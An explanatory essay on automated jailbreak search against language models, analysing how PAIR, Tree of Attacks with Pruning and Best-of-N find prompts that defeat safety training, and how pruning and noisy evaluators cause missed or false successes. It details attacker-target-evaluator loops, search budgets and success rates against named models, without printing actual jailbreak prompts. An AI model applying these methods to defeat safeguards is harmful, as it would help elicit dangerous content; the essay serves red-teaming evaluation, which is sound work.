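# How pruning in automated jailbreak search trades missed attacks against compute

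## How automated jailbreak search works and why it discards candidates

Automated jailbreak search tests a language model's safety training by using software to look for prompts that defeat it. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions that would help someone injure other people. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) counts a prompt as a jailbreak for a particular request if the model's reply supplies the forbidden information. A refusal doesn't count, nor does an answer to a different, harmless question.

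Red teaming is attacking a system on purpose to expose its weaknesses. *garak* (2024), which presents a tool for probing language models, traces the term to warfare by way of cybersecurity. Red teaming a model by hand is slow, and a developer may want to repeat the test on every new version, so there is interest in automating it. Some automated methods explore a tree of candidate prompts. The tree grows too quickly to test every candidate, so these methods score the candidates and drop the low scorers, which is called pruning. Because the scores are noisy, the search sometimes drops a line of prompts that would have worked, and the model then looks safer than it is.

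### The attacker, the target and the evaluator

The target is the language model under test. The attacker is a second language model that proposes and revises prompts. The evaluator, which many papers call the judge, scores the target's replies. Each harmful request in the test set is one goal for the search.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple version of the loop called PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. The attacker writes a candidate prompt for the goal, the target replies, and the evaluator reads both and scores whether the reply amounts to a jailbreak. If it does, the search stops and returns the prompt. Otherwise, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and score and writes a new version, and the loop repeats for up to a fixed number of rounds. The attacker sees the whole history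 of the attempt, while the target sees only the latest candidate, as if it opened a new conversation.

Other systems divide the work in the same way but use different names. *CART* (2026) has a Challenger, a Target and a Judge, and extends the loop to models that use tools. The evaluator can also be a fixed rule or a small classifier instead of a language model, as in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026). *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and picked eight evaluators to represent them. One looks for refusal phrases, three are classifiers, and four use GPT-4o with different instructions.

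The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of goals for which the search finds an attack that the evaluator labels as successful. The rate therefore depends on the evaluator as well as on the target.

### Three shapes of search

In the simplest search, each try is independent of the ones before it. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, randomly vary a request, send it to the target, and repeat until the evaluator reports success or they reach a limit of N tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when each was asked once, unaltered. The attack success rate rose to 41% within 100 varied tries and 78% within 10,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to this kind of growth and used it to forecast the results of longer searches, though *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law.

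PAIR builds a chain in which each new candidate is a revision of the previous one. Chao and colleagues ran 30 chains side by side, each at most three rounds long, so each goal took at most 90 target queries. They preferred many short chains to a few long ones because most successes came in the first or second round.

In a tree search, the attacker writes several revisions of each candidate, then several revisions of each of those. A branch is a candidate and all its descendants. Three numbers determine the size of the search: the branching factor b is how many revisions the attacker makes of each surviving candidate, the width w is how many candidates survive each cut, and the depth d is the maximum number of rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that PAIR is the special case in which b is 1 and nothing is cut. The nodes of the tree can also be turns in a conversation. In *Value Probes*,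 Jao and Lampinen (2026) search these trees for behaviours such as sycophancy and blackmail, which may surface only after several turns.

### Why a tree needs pruning

Mehrotra and colleagues use a branching factor of 4 (revisions per candidate), a width of 10 (candidates kept after each round) and a depth of 10 (rounds). Without pruning, the last round alone would produce 4^10 = 1,048,576 candidates. Keeping only ten after each round limits every round to at most 40 new candidates.

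| Round | New candidates, no cut | New candidates, ten survivors per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 40 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| All ten rounds | 1,398,100 | 340 |

The 340 candidates of the pruned search are as many as the full tree produces in its first four rounds. So for the price of four complete rounds, pruning buys ten incomplete ones. (These are ceilings. A search that succeeds early stops early.)

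Each candidate needs a call to the attacker to write it, one to the target to answer it and one to the evaluator to score the answer. At one call of each kind, the full tree takes about 4.2 million calls per goal and the pruned tree about a thousand. Chao and colleagues put the average cost of a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna-13B, a small open model, at $0.026, with an average of ten queries per success. At that rate per query, the full tree would cost roughly $3,600 per goal and the pruned tree less than a dollar. Both figures would be higher with larger models.

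Methods differ in how they divide calls among the attacker, target and evaluator. Best-of-N uses a short program instead of an attacker model to make the variations. In one arm of their experiments, Jao and Lampinen kept four conversations alive and tried two continuations of each for twelve turns, which makes 96 target replies. They ranked the replies by taking the median of three calls to Claude Opus 4.8 for each one, so they made 288 calls to a large model to sort the output of targets with between 4 and 27 billion parameters. In that setup, the evaluator limits how much of the tree a tester can search more than the target does. Published comparisons can leave out the evaluator's share of the compute. Mehrotra and colleagues measure efficiency in target queries, and their method saves some of those by having the evaluator screen candidates first, but the count doesn't include that extra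 evaluator work.

The pruning schedule sets when the search drops candidates, how many it keeps and on what evidence. An early cut can remove a large share of the final candidates. In the example above, the first cut comes after round two, when the search keeps ten of 16 candidates. Each of the six dropped would have had 4^8 = 65,536 descendants in the last round of the full tree, so the cut removes 37.5% of the final candidates before the attacker has written any of them. The share of working attacks lost may differ, because many of those descendants would be near-copies of one another and, if the scores help predict success, the six dropped candidates are less likely to lead to working attacks than the ten kept. Estimating the loss therefore requires measuring how well the scores predict success.

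### What a failed search leaves open

One working prompt proves that a target has a weakness, once someone has read the reply and confirmed that it contains what the goal asked for. No number of failed attempts can undo that finding. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because it leaves far more prompts untried than it tests. It shows only that the prompts it tried, in the form and number it tried them, did not work under that evaluator.

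Weak searches have made many published defences look stronger than they were. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had first reported attack success rates near zero. Stronger searches, better adapted to the defences, raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The early figures may have been accurate for the attacks originally tested, but they were poor guides to what a more determined attacker could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that when a red team identifies no risks, the risks are not necessarily low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

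A failed search is still informative if its budget is known. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across many harmful requests. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). That figure is a lower bound for the kinds of attack FAR.AI ran. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the time its experts needed for one category of misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, according to AISI's *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models are safer when jailbreaking them takes more time or money, but a search with a small budget is then more likely to find nothing.

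### How a search misses an attack that exists

A search can miss an attack because the attacker model may never propose it. Language models repeat themselves, and when Chao and colleagues let their chains run past 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. Independent tries can also repeat each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that N tries count as N separate attempts only if they differ, which requires some randomness in how the search writes the prompts or in how the target or its defence responds.

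The search can also make a false discard, removing a branch that would have led to a working attack. Mehrotra and colleagues describe how this can happen on a large scale. Some revisions drift away from the original goal. If more than ten of these turn up in one round and nothing filters them out, they can take all ten places, and the cut then deletes every candidate that was still on topic. False discards are hard to count because the only way to see where a dropped branch would have led is to go back and continue it. Even then, whether it would have worked is a matter of probability, since the attacker might revise the same candidate well on one run and badly on the next.

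Finally, the search may produce a working attack and fail to recognise it. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks, and compared six evaluators with the majority verdict. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the non-jailbreaks. GPT-4 missed only 7% of the jailbreaks but wrongly flagged 16% of the non-jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they considered a false claim of success the worse error in a published attack success rate. That choice is fairly harmless for a chain or a run of independent tries, because the search continues after a missed success and may soon find another. It is riskier for a tree, where a missed success receives a low score and the next cut may remove its whole branch.

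A false stop occurs when the search ends because the evaluator wrongly reports success. If nobody checks the reply, the measured attack success rate is too high. If a person checks the reply and rejects it, the goal is recorded as a failure even though the search had budget left, so the rate may be too low. Hughes and colleagues found this second problem with Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They traced the flattening of the success curves at large N to results that human graders had reclassified, rather than to a limit to the attack. They suggest using a better classifier and resuming the search from where it stopped.

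The risk of a false alarm grows with the length of the search. If the evaluator raises a false alarm on a share f of failed replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one in n replies is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f at one in a thousand, this is about 9% over PAIR's 90 queries and almost certain over 10,000. Llama Guard's 7% rate can't apply to every reply, because a false alarm would then be almost certain even within 90 queries, yet PAIR scored no successes against Claude 2.1 on 100 goals. Llama Guard therefore judged roughly 9,000 replies without a false alarm. Plain refusals are easy to classify, so the errors presumably concentrate among borderline replies, which a tree search is designed to find.

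### A branch as an arm

Deciding which branches to keep based on noisy evidence resembles the multi-armed bandit problem in statistics, which is named after the slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown average payouts and has to learn which is best by playing them. Each option is called an arm, and each noisy measurement of it is called a pull. The gap is the difference in true average value between the best arm and another arm, and a smaller gap takes more pulls to detect. In a tree search, the arms are branches and the pulls are scored replies, so if the best branch would average a score of 6 and another 5, the gap is 1. The analogy fits best when the arms are finished prompts that no longer change. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) applies bandit algorithms to a fixed collection of such prompts. It reports that when the collection contained only the ten weakest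 jailbreaks, several of the algorithms still reached an attack success rate of about 50% across 15 targets, compared with about 20% for a baseline called the Uniform Priors Attack.

A search can misjudge a prompt if it tries it only once. Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had already succeeded once and sent each to its target 100 more times, keeping the target's usual randomness. On average the prompts worked again about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A search that judged such a prompt by one reply would, more often than not, have scored a working attack as a failure.

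## The two pruning steps in Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Mehrotra and colleagues built the tree search Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The worked example above used its settings (b = 4, w = 10, d = 10). In each round, the search can drop candidates at two points. First, an off-topic filter removes prompts whose request no longer matches the goal, before the target sees them. A score cut then keeps the candidates whose replies came closest to a jailbreak. A noisy score can cause this second step to discard a promising branch, but the published experiments mostly test the filter.

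### One round of the search

The tree starts from a single root, which holds the goal and an empty history. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker writes b revisions of every surviving candidate. It reads the history of that branch (the earlier prompts, the target's replies and their scores) but not the history of the others.
2. The evaluator reads each revision and answers yes or no to one question: does this prompt ask for the same information as the goal? The search deletes every revision that gets a no.
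3. The target answers the revisions that remain, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak, and the search stops and returns that prompt.
4. If no reply scored 10 and more than w candidates remain, the search keeps the w with the highest scores and deletes the rest. It breaks ties arbitrarily.

The filter may delete every revision in a round or none of them. The score cut keeps up to a fixed number of candidates, judging each by a single score of a single reply. GPT-4, the evaluator in the main experiments, didn't always give the same reply the same score. Mehrotra and colleagues considered scoring each reply several times but expected this to take much longer for little benefit.

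Mehrotra and colleagues needed the filter because most of the prompts their attacker, Vicuna-13B, wrote were off topic. They found that after an off-topic prompt, the next one in the branch was up to 50% more likely to be off topic too, even though the attacker's input included its earlier attempts and how badly they did.

### When the score cut starts to matter

If the filter removes nothing, a failed search sends the target all 340 candidates counted earlier (4 + 16 + 8 × 40). Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser ceiling of 400 (w × b × d), which counts the first two rounds as if they also had 40 candidates each.

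The first score cut comes after round two, when the target has already answered 20 queries. The search has often jailbroken an easy target by then, so it ends before the score cut removes anything.

Removals by the filter usually delay the score cut further. Suppose the filter rejects half of all revisions. On average the target then sees 2 candidates in round one, 4 in round two, 8 in round three and 16 in round four. The score cut first acts after round four, at 30 queries, and a search that fails sends about 150 queries in total instead of 340. (Removals can also bring the score cut forward, but only to 14 queries. That takes three survivors in round one and 11 of their 12 revisions in round two.)

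### Results on 50 goals

Mehrotra and colleagues released their paper in 2023 and published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, so the final version includes models from both years. The main test set has 50 harmful requests in 32 categories, which Chao and colleagues had selected for PAIR. GPT-4 decided which attacks had succeeded, and Mehrotra and colleagues also graded the replies by hand without knowing which method had produced each one.

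| Target | TAP success, GPT-4 grading | TAP success, human grading | TAP mean queries | PAIR success, GPT-4 grading | PAIR mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 84% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 4% | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 80% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 76% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
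| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 70% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 76% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 42% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

The mean query counts include failed goals as well as successful ones. Mehrotra and colleagues generated a second set of 123 goals after finishing most of their experiments. TAP succeeded on 85% of these against GPT-4-Turbo, with a mean of 28.0 queries, so its design doesn't seem to be overfitted to the first 50 goals.

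TAP beat PAIR on every target, usually with fewer queries, though it used more on Claude 3 Opus. Against Llama-2, PAIR failed on every goal at a mean of exactly 60.0 queries, which suggests that each PAIR search had a limit of 60. TAP averaged almost twice that many on Claude 3 Opus, so some of its lead on that target may come from being allowed more queries.

On four of the nine targets, TAP's mean is below 20 queries, so the average search ended before the score cut would normally begin. The means also limit how long the failed searches can have been. Against GPT-4-Turbo, 50 goals at a mean of 22.5 queries make 1,125 queries in total. Even if all 42 successes took a single query each, the eight failures averaged no more than 135, well short of 340. If those failures averaged 100 queries, the successes averaged fewer than eight, and most of them must have come in the first two rounds.

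Llama-2 was much harder to jailbreak, but its results are also a weak test of the score cut. The 48 failed searches averaged at most 69 queries. If they ran for all ten rounds, that is about seven queries per round, fewer than the ten candidates the score cut would have kept. Only Claude 3 Opus has a mean query count that suggests many candidates regularly reached the score cut, but Mehrotra and colleagues ran their ablations on GPT-4-Turbo.

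### What the ablations tested

Mehrotra and colleagues ran ablations of TAP, removing one part at a time to see how much it contributed. One version had no off-topic filter, and another had no branching. In a separate experiment, they replaced the ten-point score with a yes-or-no verdict.

| Version, against GPT-4-Turbo | Success | Mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic filter | 72% | 55.4 |
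| No branching (b = 1) | 48% | 33.1 |
| Yes-or-no scores | 86% | 23.4 |

The paper's name for the version without the filter, "TAP-No-Prune", is misleading because that version still keeps only the ten highest-scoring prompts after each round. Comparing it with full TAP therefore measures the effect of the filter but not of the score cut. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute its lower success rate to the crowding-out described earlier. This would require off-topic prompts to have scored at least as well as on-topic ones, which is plausible if most on-topic prompts were refused outright. If this explanation is right, the filter helps partly by preventing the score cut from removing good branches.

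The drop in success may also be chance. The full method succeeded on 42 of 50 goals and the version without the filter on 36. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about 23% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of dropping the filter to 28 points against. A test would need roughly 185 goals per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 84% against 72%.

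That calculation treats the two sets of results as independent, although both versions attacked the same 50 goals. A paired test would count only the goals that one version solved and the other missed. If the full method solved six goals that the version without the filter missed, and missed none that it solved, the p-value would be 0.03. If the version without the filter solved even one goal that the full method missed, the p-value would rise to 0.07. We can't tell from the published totals which case applies. The 59% saving in queries looks more reliable, though Mehrotra and colleagues give no measure of its spread.

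Later work on a different kind of search supports filtering. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trains an attacker to hold multi-turn conversations and removes malformed and off-topic branches from its training trees. Without either filter, the attack success rate was 47.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, 69.5% on Mistral-7B and 37.0% on Gemma-2-9B, and the paper reports that filtering was crucial on all three. This is also evidence about relevance filters, not about cutting by score.

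The loss from removing branching is too large to be chance (p < 0.001), but its cause is less certain. A search with b = 1 is a single chain and sends few queries, so Mehrotra and colleagues repeated it 40 times per goal and counted the goal as solved if any repetition succeeded. The 26 goals that failed used at most 63 queries each on average, which is fewer than two per repetition, although each chain could have run for ten rounds. The filter probably ended them early, because a chain has only one candidate at a time and nothing left to revise if that candidate goes off topic. If so, the experiment compared a tree with a set of chains that mostly ended after one or two prompts. Branching helps when the attacker often goes off topic, but it might help less with a more reliable attacker.

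### A query count that doesn't fit

The mean of 55.4 queries without the filter is lower than the algorithm should allow. In that version, 14 of the 50 goals failed. With no filter to remove candidates, each failed search should have sent the full 340 queries, so these failures alone would bring the mean to 95.

A later implementation, PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.tap*, suggests one explanation. Its filtering step also cuts the list of candidates to the width before querying the target. At the paper's settings, the target then gets 4 queries in round one and at most 10 in each later round, for a maximum of 94. A mean of 55.4 is possible under that limit, but the mean of 116.2 on Claude 3 Opus exceeds it. Unless many candidates were lost for some other reason, such as the attacker returning malformed text, those two means can't come from the same version of the algorithm.

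The difference affects what TAP results can show about pruning. In PandaGuard's version, the score cut keeps ten candidates, and no more than ten reach it. Because every score is also at least 1, the cut removes nothing. All the discarding happens in the earlier step, which relies on a yes-or-no answer about relevance, so most of the on-topic candidates will be tied.

The code shuffles the candidates to break those ties at random, but then sorts them by score and list position together, which undoes the shuffle and favours the revisions written last. If all 40 revisions in a round are on topic, the code keeps the fourth revision of each of the ten parents and drops the other 30 before they reach the target. From round three onwards, the search is then ten parallel chains rather than a tree. An evaluator who reports a result "with TAP" should therefore say which implementation produced it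 and how many candidates each pruning step removed.

### Replacing the ten-point score with a yes or no

The yes-or-no experiment comes closest to testing the score cut. In the standard version, the score cut favors a candidate whose reply scored 7 over one whose reply scored 2. With yes-or-no verdicts, any yes ends the search, so every candidate that reaches the score cut has received a no. They all tie, and the search keeps ten of them arbitrarily.

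The success rate rose from 84% to 86%, a difference of one goal, and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 23.4. If the ten-point scores had been good at picking out promising branches, there should have been a clear drop in success or a clear rise in queries, so the scores may have contributed very little to the choice of which branches survived. The evaluator's judgment of what counts as a success still matters a great deal, since weaker evaluators sharply reduced TAP's success rate.

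This is suggestive evidence but not a clean test, because the attacker also receives the scores. Its instructions are to raise the score, and a 6 gives it more information than a plain no. Changing the scale therefore changed both the pruning by score and the attacker's feedback. Simpler feedback might have helped the attacker enough to mask the harm from pruning arbitrarily. A yes-or-no question may also set a different bar for success than a score of 10. A cleaner experiment would keep the feedback the same and choose the survivors at random.

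The experiment was also small, with 50 goals per version, so the 95% interval for the change in success runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 16. Most of the goals probably never reached a score cut, since attacks on GPT-4-Turbo usually succeeded within the first two rounds. A useless score and a moderately useful one could both have produced this result. If the searches used code like PandaGuard's, the experiment didn't test the score cut, because the cut would have had nothing to remove under either scale.

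### Later tests on harder targets

Later researchers have mostly run TAP as a baseline. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (2025) reran it on 50 goals from the same family of test sets. Against GPT-3.5, TAP succeeded on 78% of goals with a mean of 26.3 queries, close to the original 76% with 23.1. Against Gemma-9B-v2, it succeeded on 74% with a mean of 14.48 queries, which is again below the point where a score cut would normally begin.

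Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) report the most informative rerun in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*. They chose GPT-OSS 120B as a target because it resists attacks well. They used the same 50 goals, kept the width and depth at 10, and lowered the branching factor to 3. They ran each of the five attackers three times.

| Attacker | TAP success against GPT-OSS 120B | Mean queries |
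| --- | --- | --- |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 56.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% | 53.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 37.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 29.8 |

Changing the attacker while keeping the pruning rule fixed moved the success rate by 53 points, far more than the 12-point difference between TAP with and without its filter. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so size alone does not explain the difference between attackers. Morasso and colleagues give 95% intervals of 34% to 49% for the weakest attacker and 89% to 97% for the strongest. These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they are calculated as if three runs on the same 50 goals were 150 independent trials, but the gap between them is much too wide for that to matter.

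The lower branching factor delayed the score cut, which a target this hard should otherwise have triggered more often. With b = 3, the first three rounds have 3, 9 and 27 candidates, so if no candidates are removed earlier, the score cut first acts after 39 queries. On average, the two strongest attackers finished before that point. With the weakest attacker, failed searches averaged at most about 117 queries out of a possible 249. Morasso and colleagues didn't vary the width, so their results can't distinguish goals the attacker could never have solved from goals it lost to pruning.

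Testing tools differ in the size of tree they search by default. garak keeps the original branching factor of 4, width of 10 and depth of 10. Microsoft's red-teaming tool, documented on Azure's GitHub site, defaults to a branching factor of 2, a width of 3 and a depth of 5. By the same w × b × d formula, its maximum is 30 queries, against 400 for the original settings. When a default run finds no jailbreak, that result therefore reflects a much smaller search in Microsoft's tool than in garak, even though both call the method TAP.

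*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used an even narrower version of TAP. It starts with seven candidates and keeps two, so the score cut can remove five after only seven queries. This version still performed best among the attack methods compared, including PAIR, across many attacker-target pairs with 50 goals per pair. A severe score cut therefore doesn't ruin the method, but the comparison doesn't show how many goals the cut lost because it included no wider version of TAP.

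No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied TAP's width alone against a hard target. The nearest experiment attacks misinformation classifiers instead. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) searches for small changes to a text that make a classifier mislabel it, and varies the width, the number of candidates kept at each step. At a width of 10, the search succeeded on 93% of 30 examples with a mean of 531 queries. At 20, it succeeded on all 30 with 1,334 queries, so a width of 50 could not improve the success rate and used 5,308 queries. Going from 10 to 20 took two and a half times the queries and gained only two examples, a difference well within chance (p = 0.49). The branching factor also rose with the width, so even that gain may not have come from pruning less.

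## How the scores that decide survival go wrong

The single score on which TAP keeps or drops a branch can mislead the search for five reasons:

- Chance in the target's reply: a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.
- Chance in the evaluator: if the evaluator is a language model, it may give the same reply a 3 on one call and a 5 on another.
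- Steady bias: the evaluator may score some kinds of reply too high or too low every time.
- Coarse scales: if the evaluator uses only a few different scores, many candidates tie, and the search has to choose among them arbitrarily.
- Unfamiliar outputs: attacks can produce replies unlike those its developers used to train or check the evaluator, and its errors there may be larger and harder to predict.

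Averaging several scores removes only random error, and it matters what the search repeats. Suppose the target's randomness adds variance σ_t² to a candidate's score and the evaluator's adds σ_e². If the search collects n replies to the same prompt and scores each one m times, the average has variance

σ_t²/n + σ_e²/(nm)

and any steady bias stays in it at full size. Say the standard deviations are 2 points for the target and 1 point for the evaluator. One score of one reply then has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Scoring that reply ten times only brings this down to 2.0. Scoring ten replies once each takes the same number of evaluator calls and brings it down to 0.7, but it needs ten times as many target queries.

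| Source of error | Score the same reply again | Get and score new replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance in the target's reply | No effect | Averages out |
| Chance in the evaluator | Averages out | Averages out |
| Steady bias | No effect | No effect |
| Coarse scale | Breaks ties only if scores vary | Breaks ties only if scores vary |
| Unfamiliar outputs | Removes only the evaluator's random error | Removes only random error |

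A bias shared by every branch affects the stopping rule more than the cut. If the evaluator takes two points off every reply to a goal, the branches keep their order, but a reply that deserves a 10 gets an 8, so the search continues. Bias can cause a false discard at the cut only if it differs between branches, for instance if the evaluator marks down replies in one format but not another.

### Chance in the target's reply

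Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 1.0, the label changed between seeds for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely word, the label still changed for 5% to 12%.

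These requests used no jailbreak, and the models refused most of them. The more often a model complied with a request, the less stable the request's labels were, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. A tree search looks for borderline replies, so its scores may be noisier than Larsen's averages.

Mehrotra and colleagues ran their targets at temperature 0 where they could. This makes a search easier to repeat, but it can miss prompts that work when people use the model at a higher temperature. A prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in ten in deployment will probably get a refusal at temperature 0. Repeating the prompt will probably bring the same refusal, so pruning may well drop the branch. Someone who sends that prompt to the deployed model 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.9^20).

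Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. Larsen got the same text from all five seeds on 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The likely cause is small rounding differences in the graphics processors that run the models.

### Chance in the evaluator

The identical replies also let Larsen measure the evaluator's noise separately. Across all temperatures, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama replies and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 replies. At temperature 0, it gave mixed labels on nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five replies matched exactly. If that rate held for all 876 requests, evaluator noise alone would produce mixed labels on about 51 of them. Larsen counted 81 for Qwen at temperature 0, so much of the apparent instability may have come from the evaluator.

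Evaluators can be much noisier on other tasks. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had language models judge answers from MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, three times each. Even the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

By contrast, *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both images and text, reports that rescoring the same outputs three times barely changed each model's average score. But the scores of individual replies can vary even when the average is stable, and pruning by score depends on those individual scores.

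Repeated scoring can increase error if the search combines the scores badly. When Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks found on one target also worked on another, they ran GPT-4's check ten times per prompt and counted a success if any of the ten was positive. This rule biases the results toward success. If an evaluator wrongly passes a failed reply 2% of the time, independently on each call, the chance of at least one wrong pass in ten is 18%. A majority vote would have made such errors very rare.

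### Steady bias and the evaluator swap

An evaluator can give the same wrong score every time, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) separately measures how well an evaluator's repeated scores match each other and how well they match human ratings.

In Larsen's data, evaluators disagreed with each other more often than a single evaluator gave inconsistent labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B disagreed on 10.9% of about 35,000 replies, at least three times the rate at which Claude labelled identical replies differently. Identical replies may be easier to label, since many are probably stock refusals. Of the 2,915 replies that Claude labelled as compliance, Llama labelled 940 as refusals. Calling each evaluator ten times wouldn't show which was right.

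Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 as the evaluator inside TAP and showed how much that choice can matter. The target was GPT-4-Turbo, and GPT-4 still graded the final results.

| Evaluator inside the search | Success | Mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4% | 4.4 |
| Check for refusal phrases | 4% | 5.6 |
| Llama Guard | 26% | 78.7 |

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator, the average search ended after 4.4 queries, and the first round alone can have four. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that the evaluator marked failed prompts as successes, so the search stopped and returned them. The check for refusal phrases failed in the same way. Few of these searches can have lasted long enough to reach a score cut, so the fall from 84% to 4% shows the effect of false stops and isn't evidence about false discards.

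The Llama Guard result is harder to interpret. This version had no off-topic filter, and Llama Guard judged each reply without seeing the goal, so it could count a reply as a success for harmful content unrelated to that goal. PandaGuard's version of the algorithm, described above, allows at most 94 queries per search. If the limit were 340, a mean of 78.7 would imply many false stops. With a limit of 94, all 37 failed searches could have run to the end, with the 13 successes averaging about 35 queries each. Llama Guard might then have missed working attacks instead of raising false alarms, which is plausible given its high miss rate in Chao and colleagues' test.

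Mehrotra and colleagues put GPT-4's error rates as a judge at 13% false positives and 0% false negatives, but their human grading casts doubt on the second figure. A false negative can make a search discard a prompt that has just worked. For PAIR's attacks on GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4 counted successes on 44% of the 50 goals and the human graders on 58%. If both graded the same replies, GPT-4 missed at least seven of the 29 successes that people found, or 24%. For PAIR on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 56% and 68%, so on the same assumption it missed at least six of 34. The human graders worked from different guidelines, which may account for part of the gap.

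Short replies could also bias the scores. Mehrotra and colleagues generated only 150 tokens per reply, roughly a paragraph. If a target tends to open with warnings and give the harmful details later, these replies would contain mostly warnings, and the evaluator would consistently score them too low.

### Coarse scales and ties

Judges may use only a few points of a ten-point scale, because plain refusals should all score 1. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three evaluators gave mostly 1s and 2s. Suppose 40 candidates reach TAP's cut, which keeps ten, and only three score above 1. The other 37 are tied for the remaining seven places, so each has a 19% chance of surviving, however promising it is.

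Rescoring won't separate candidate prompts that all drew refusals if the evaluator gives every refusal a 1 every time. A little noise can help, because if the evaluator always gives a flat refusal a 1 but sometimes gives a hesitant one a 2, their average scores will differ after enough calls.

Using fewer categories makes scores more stable. Larsen found that labels changed on 24.9% of requests when there were three categories. Merging partial compliance with full compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and merging it with refusal instead reduced the figure to 11.4%. But after either merge, the scores no longer distinguish partial answers from the category they joined. This matters for pruning because a partial answer may be the best sign that a branch is making progress.

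### Unfamiliar outputs and the Coin Flip audit

Developers usually check an evaluator on a fixed set of replies, but attacks can change what replies look like. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested evaluators on replies produced by real attacks. They compared five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests picked at random from HarmBench, a standard test set. The attacks were sending the request unaltered, Best-of-N, PAIR, and two methods that optimise a string of text added to the request. One of these two methods, GCG-REINFORCE, uses an evaluator's verdicts to guide the optimisation.

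An evaluator called StrongREJECT selected the replies that it scored as harmful. People then rated those replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues compared these ratings with the verdicts of four other evaluators.

The team labelled 2,370 replies themselves and obtained 4,272 more labels through a commercial service. These add up to the 6,642 in the abstract, so the 6,442 in the introduction is a mistake. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but these percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the total. The counts look right, because the paper also reports that the number of replies falls as the rating rises. Nearly four in five of the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged were therefore judged harmless by people.

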